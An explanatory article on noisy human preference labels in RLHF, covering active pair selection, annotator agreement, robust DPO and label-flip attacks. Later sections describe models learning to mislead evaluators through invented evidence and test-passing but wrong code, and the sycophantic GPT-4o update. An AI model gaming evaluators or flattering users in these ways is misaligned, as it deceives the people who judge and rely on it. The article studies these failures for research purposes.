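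If every comparison has the same probability η of being flipped, and η is below one half, the better answer still wins most comparisons, but the win rates no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a beats b 90% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a should beat c 98.8% of the time. With η = 0.2, the observed rates are 74% for a against b, 74% for b against c and 79% for a against c. But scores that give 74% for the first two pairs imply 89% for a against c, so the reward model can't match all three observed rates.

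### Choosing which answers to compare

A query in this setting is a request to compare two answers to the same prompt. The pool of possible queries is not fixed, because the language model can write as many answers as the developer wants and its answers change during training.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a comparison as informative when the answers have very different features and the annotator's choice isn't close to certain. For a given difference in features, the information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the annotator prefers the first answer. This product is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for a pair that people would split 90 to 10. The measure therefore favours evenly matched pairs, much as uncertainty sampling favours examples near the decision boundary.

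Wrong labels can strengthen or reverse the preference for close pairs. If annotators mislabel 20% of all pairs, the information falls to 0.09 for the even pair and 0.015 for the clear one, so the even pair gives six times as much information rather than three. But if they mislabel 35% of close pairs and only 5% of clear ones, the even pair gives about 0.02 and the clear pair about 0.05, which makes the clear pair the better query.

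Recent methods differ in which pairs of answers they select. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) favours pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. *AERO* (2026) discards a pair as inherently ambiguous if its models estimate the probability that one answer is preferred at between roughly 29% and 71%. However, a reward model that has learned nothing about a pair will also give an estimate near 50%, so this filter may discard comparisons needed to train it.

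### Whether active choice beats random choice

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found almost no advantage for active selection over random selection. They used DPO to train language models with up to 7 billion parameters on answers that each model wrote during training. Their active method chose the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the answer pairs with the largest predicted gap in quality. Judged by a strong reward model, the trained models beat their starting versions about 50 to 60% of the time, whether the pairs were chosen actively or at random. Active selection took about 20 times as long per cycle.

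The one exception was a small model, Gemma-2B, trained to be harmless. Some of its runs with random pairs collapsed, and average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active choice, accuracy hardly changed. Active choice may therefore help protect fragile models from collapse.

The most favourable result comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report that their method needs fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect a million labels to match a billion. Their method chooses comparisons using estimates of the reward model's uncertainty, updates the reward model and the language model continually as labels arrive, and adds a small bonus to every reward. The tenfold reduction in labels reflects all three features together, so it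 doesn't show how much active choice of comparisons contributes.

Neither result settles what happens when preferences are noisy. Oh and colleagues got their labels from other models and didn't vary the error rate. *ActiveDPO* (2025) says in a footnote that different active methods should perform similarly on very noisy data, but this is an expectation, not a finding. It is plausible because a method can't exploit differences between pairs if the labels carry little information about any of them.

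### How often people agree

Two people who compare the same answers pick the same one about 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 72.1% of the time. Specialists don't necessarily agree more often. In *GDPval* (2025), people compared pieces of work from their own occupations, spent over an hour on each comparison on average, and agreed 71% of the time.

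Annotators for HH-RLHF, a public dataset that many researchers use to train reward models, agreed with the researchers who collected it 63% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people relabelled pairs of answers from the dataset, and their choices matched the original labels only 56.1% of the time.

Agreement rates between annotators depend heavily on whether they may call a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two human annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time and preferred different answers 10% of the time. Most of their disagreements were between a preference and a tie.

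Lay annotators can also differ from specialists in a consistent direction, a bias that a larger crowd would not remove. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared the two groups' ratings on 21 aspects of empathy. Median agreement beyond chance was 0.33, where 1 is perfect, and the crowd's average rating was higher than the specialists' on 18 of the 21 aspects.

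People don't always agree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

If each person has a fixed preference and each reply is independently wrong with probability η, a person's two replies match with probability (1 − η)² + η². This equals 0.68 when η = 0.2, the rate in the Bradley–Terry example. With so few comparisons, error rates from about 12% to 31% are plausible. The estimate may also be too high, because people can change their minds and a tie on the second occasion counted as a mismatch.

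### Error and taste

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes label noise from preference ambiguity, where several answers are valid for users who want different things. If one person prefers a long answer and another prefers a short one, both labels can be correct.

A single reward model can't separate differences in preference from labelling mistakes. Suppose that 60% of users always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. Short answers win 60% of the comparisons, just as they would if everyone preferred short answers but chose the long one by mistake 40% of the time. In both cases, the reward model scores short answers about 0.4 higher. A language model that maximises this score writes short answers for everyone, including the 40% of users who prefer long ones. If the developer had hired annotators who mostly liked long answers, everyone would get long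 answers instead.

Asking the same people again would show whether they have steady tastes or make random mistakes. Users with steady tastes would repeat their choice every time, while people who make mistakes 40% of the time would repeat it only 52% of the time. According to Wu, the usual assumption is that each pair needs only one annotation. If most preference datasets follow it, they can't be used for this check.

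*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a real case of mixed preferences. Its 87 participants compared answers that drew on personal details from their past chats with answers that did not. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the personal answer 38.7% of the time and the other one 41.9%, and the rest were ties. A reward model that scored only the general style would rate the two almost equally, although people had a preference in about four cases out of five. A reward model with access to each user's memories predicted clear preferences with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the answers directly. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference."

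Actively choosing which pairs to label can make the problem worse. When people disagree about two answers because their tastes differ, the answers look close in quality, so a learner that favours close pairs may use many of its labels on disagreements that more labels can't settle.

### Training that allows for wrong labels

Robust DPO corrects for random flips by subtracting their expected effect. Write L for the usual loss when the model trains on a label as given, and L′ for the loss if the label were reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

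((1 − η)L − ηL′) / (1 − 2η).

With η = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33L − 0.33L′. If the recorded label is right four times in five, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label on average, because the terms for the wrong label cancel. However, the correction gives individual labels more weight, so the result varies more between samples.

The cancellation requires every label to have the same known chance of being wrong. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes the learner knows this rate, but in practice tunes it on held-out data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates a noise rate of 39% in HH-RLHF and argues that the rate varies by example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. The lower agreement on slight preferences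 supports this view. A uniform correction is too large for clear pairs and too small for doubtful ones, and treats differences of taste as mistakes.

During training, *CompassDPO* (2026) weakens updates that conflict with the model's current preferences and limits how much a few extreme examples can contribute, without assuming a uniform rate of label errors. This works only if the model's current preferences are mostly right. In tests that flipped up to 30% of the labels at random, every method lost performance as the noise increased, but CompassDPO did best throughout. Random flips are the easiest case for a method like this, because the wrong labels rarely reinforce one another. Other methods deal with deliberately poisoned preference data, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proves limits on the damage from a fixed number of flipped labels,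 under simplifying assumptions about the model.

Wu measured how much it matters which labels are flipped by training reward models on HH-RLHF with 30% of the labels reversed. Most of the signal remained when the reversed pairs were those with the clearest preferences, but almost none remained when they were the closest pairs. In the latter case, the smaller of his two models reversed 40% of preferences, almost as many as the 44% it reversed when half of all labels were flipped at random.

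Uy found no such effect, but Uy's simulated expert was usually right even on the hardest examples, while Wu reversed every label in the closest 30% of pairs. Wu's result also suggests that confident mistakes, which strongly affect logistic regression, may not affect large networks as strongly.

Developers could easily miss the damage that wrong labels do to a reward model. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 points. In another test, Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The model trained with half its labels reversed picked no better than chance, yet the scores of its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

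### Training on whatever wins approval

In the earlier sections, the examples existed before anyone judged them, or an attacker made them. Here the language model being judged writes them, and training makes it write more of whatever people approve. If evaluators have a weakness, training can lead the model to exploit it, even if nobody intends to deceive them.

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer. Half are correct, and evaluators approve 80% of those. Another 45% are plainly wrong, and evaluators approve 20% of those. The last 5% are wrong but persuasive, and evaluators approve 90% of those. In each round of training, each kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to its approval rate.

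| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Persuasive wrong answers | Answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 54% | 27% |
| 3 | 86% | 12% | 81% | 84% |
| 10 | 75% | 25% | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 49% | 51% | 85% | 90% |

Training helps a lot at first because it removes the plainly wrong answers. After that, approval keeps rising while the answers get worse. The evaluators haven't changed, but their false-approval rate, the share of wrong answers they approve, rises from 27% to 90%. The standard noise models don't describe this because, in them, training doesn't affect which examples the expert will see.

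The example assumes that some wrong answers are more convincing than the correct ones. If evaluators approved correct answers 95% of the time, the correct answers would eventually be favoured over the wrong ones.

### A test with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) appears to report the first controlled test of this effect in which the researchers didn't try to make a model deceptive. One small language model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model against either a general reward model trained on public votes on chatbot answers or one trained on human judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing each problem's two simplest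 tests, which imitated how evaluators had checked programs in a pilot study.

Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged the model's answers from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The last column below covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

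| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more accurate. The reading model learned to invent or select convincing evidence, and the programs became harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less.

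Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much this shows about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* they report that the original code cut the passages to 482 tokens during training, which left 86 to 88% of the examples without enough information to find the right answer, and that the reward model didn't get the passage at all. When they restored the passages for both models and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering, accuracy with the general reward model rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model.

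*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many companies outside the leading laboratories also truncate their inputs, and that a reward model that is not given the passage represents people who have no time to check a long text.

The critics are more convincing about the reading task. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its approval only by becoming more persuasive, so the experiment was unlikely to produce any other result. The results from human evaluators still show that training against an uninformative reward can make people worse at spotting errors. The programming result is harder to dismiss. The critics found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but they write that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

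### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A similar problem occurred in ChatGPT when OpenAI updated its underlying model, GPT-4o, on 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. According to the company's early assessment, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their votes probably added to the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory, among other things, and OpenAI doesn't claim to have isolated the cause.

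OpenAI's checks before releasing the update used much the same signal as the training. The users who tried the update liked it, and the automated evaluations looked good but didn't test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

This is good evidence that optimising for approval can go wrong at scale, but it comes from users voting on their own conversations, not paid annotators checking facts. Chandna and colleagues accept that models have learned to exploit user feedback, and doubt only what the 2024 experiment shows about annotators.

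### Helping evaluators judge better

More effort alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent errors. Wen and colleagues let their programming evaluators write tests and run the code. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on programs from the model before training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but their error rate was 14 percentage points higher. The model had been trained against tests similar to those the evaluators wrote.

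Specialist graders can correct some of the lay annotators' biases, such as the inflated empathy ratings. But the figures measure agreement, not accuracy, and with 71% agreement among professionals, many of their labels could still be wrong. At an hour per comparison, one specialist would also need about five working years to produce 10,000 labels. It might be sensible to use specialists only for the comparisons on which lay annotators disagree, plus a random sample of the rest.

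Language models can also help evaluators by writing critiques of an answer or by debating each other in front of a judge. The relevant measure is how much these aids improve evaluators' accuracy on answers that training has made persuasive. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most work on such aids had not used subtle, misleading errors, though one study of critiques had. Good results on ordinary mistakes may not carry over to persuasive ones, since an automated detector that was nearly perfect on a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model.

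Help from a model can also introduce errors. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowd workers who saw a language model's suggested labels on a subjective task moved their own labels towards the suggestions, and left open whether specialists would resist better. If the critic and the reward model share a bias, an annotator who follows the critic will confirm that bias.

Asking annotators to explain their choices is cheaper, but it is a poor check. In Wu's study of 50 people, the page that asked for an explanation sometimes presented the answer a participant had rejected as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other, incorrect answer as "specific and accurate".

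Evidence that wasn't used to train the model is more promising, where it exists. The programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each, while evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple ones. A program that looks correct to a hurried evaluator will often fail one of the supplied tests. Personal advice has no equivalent tests, and an evaluator may have to wait months to find out whether it was good.
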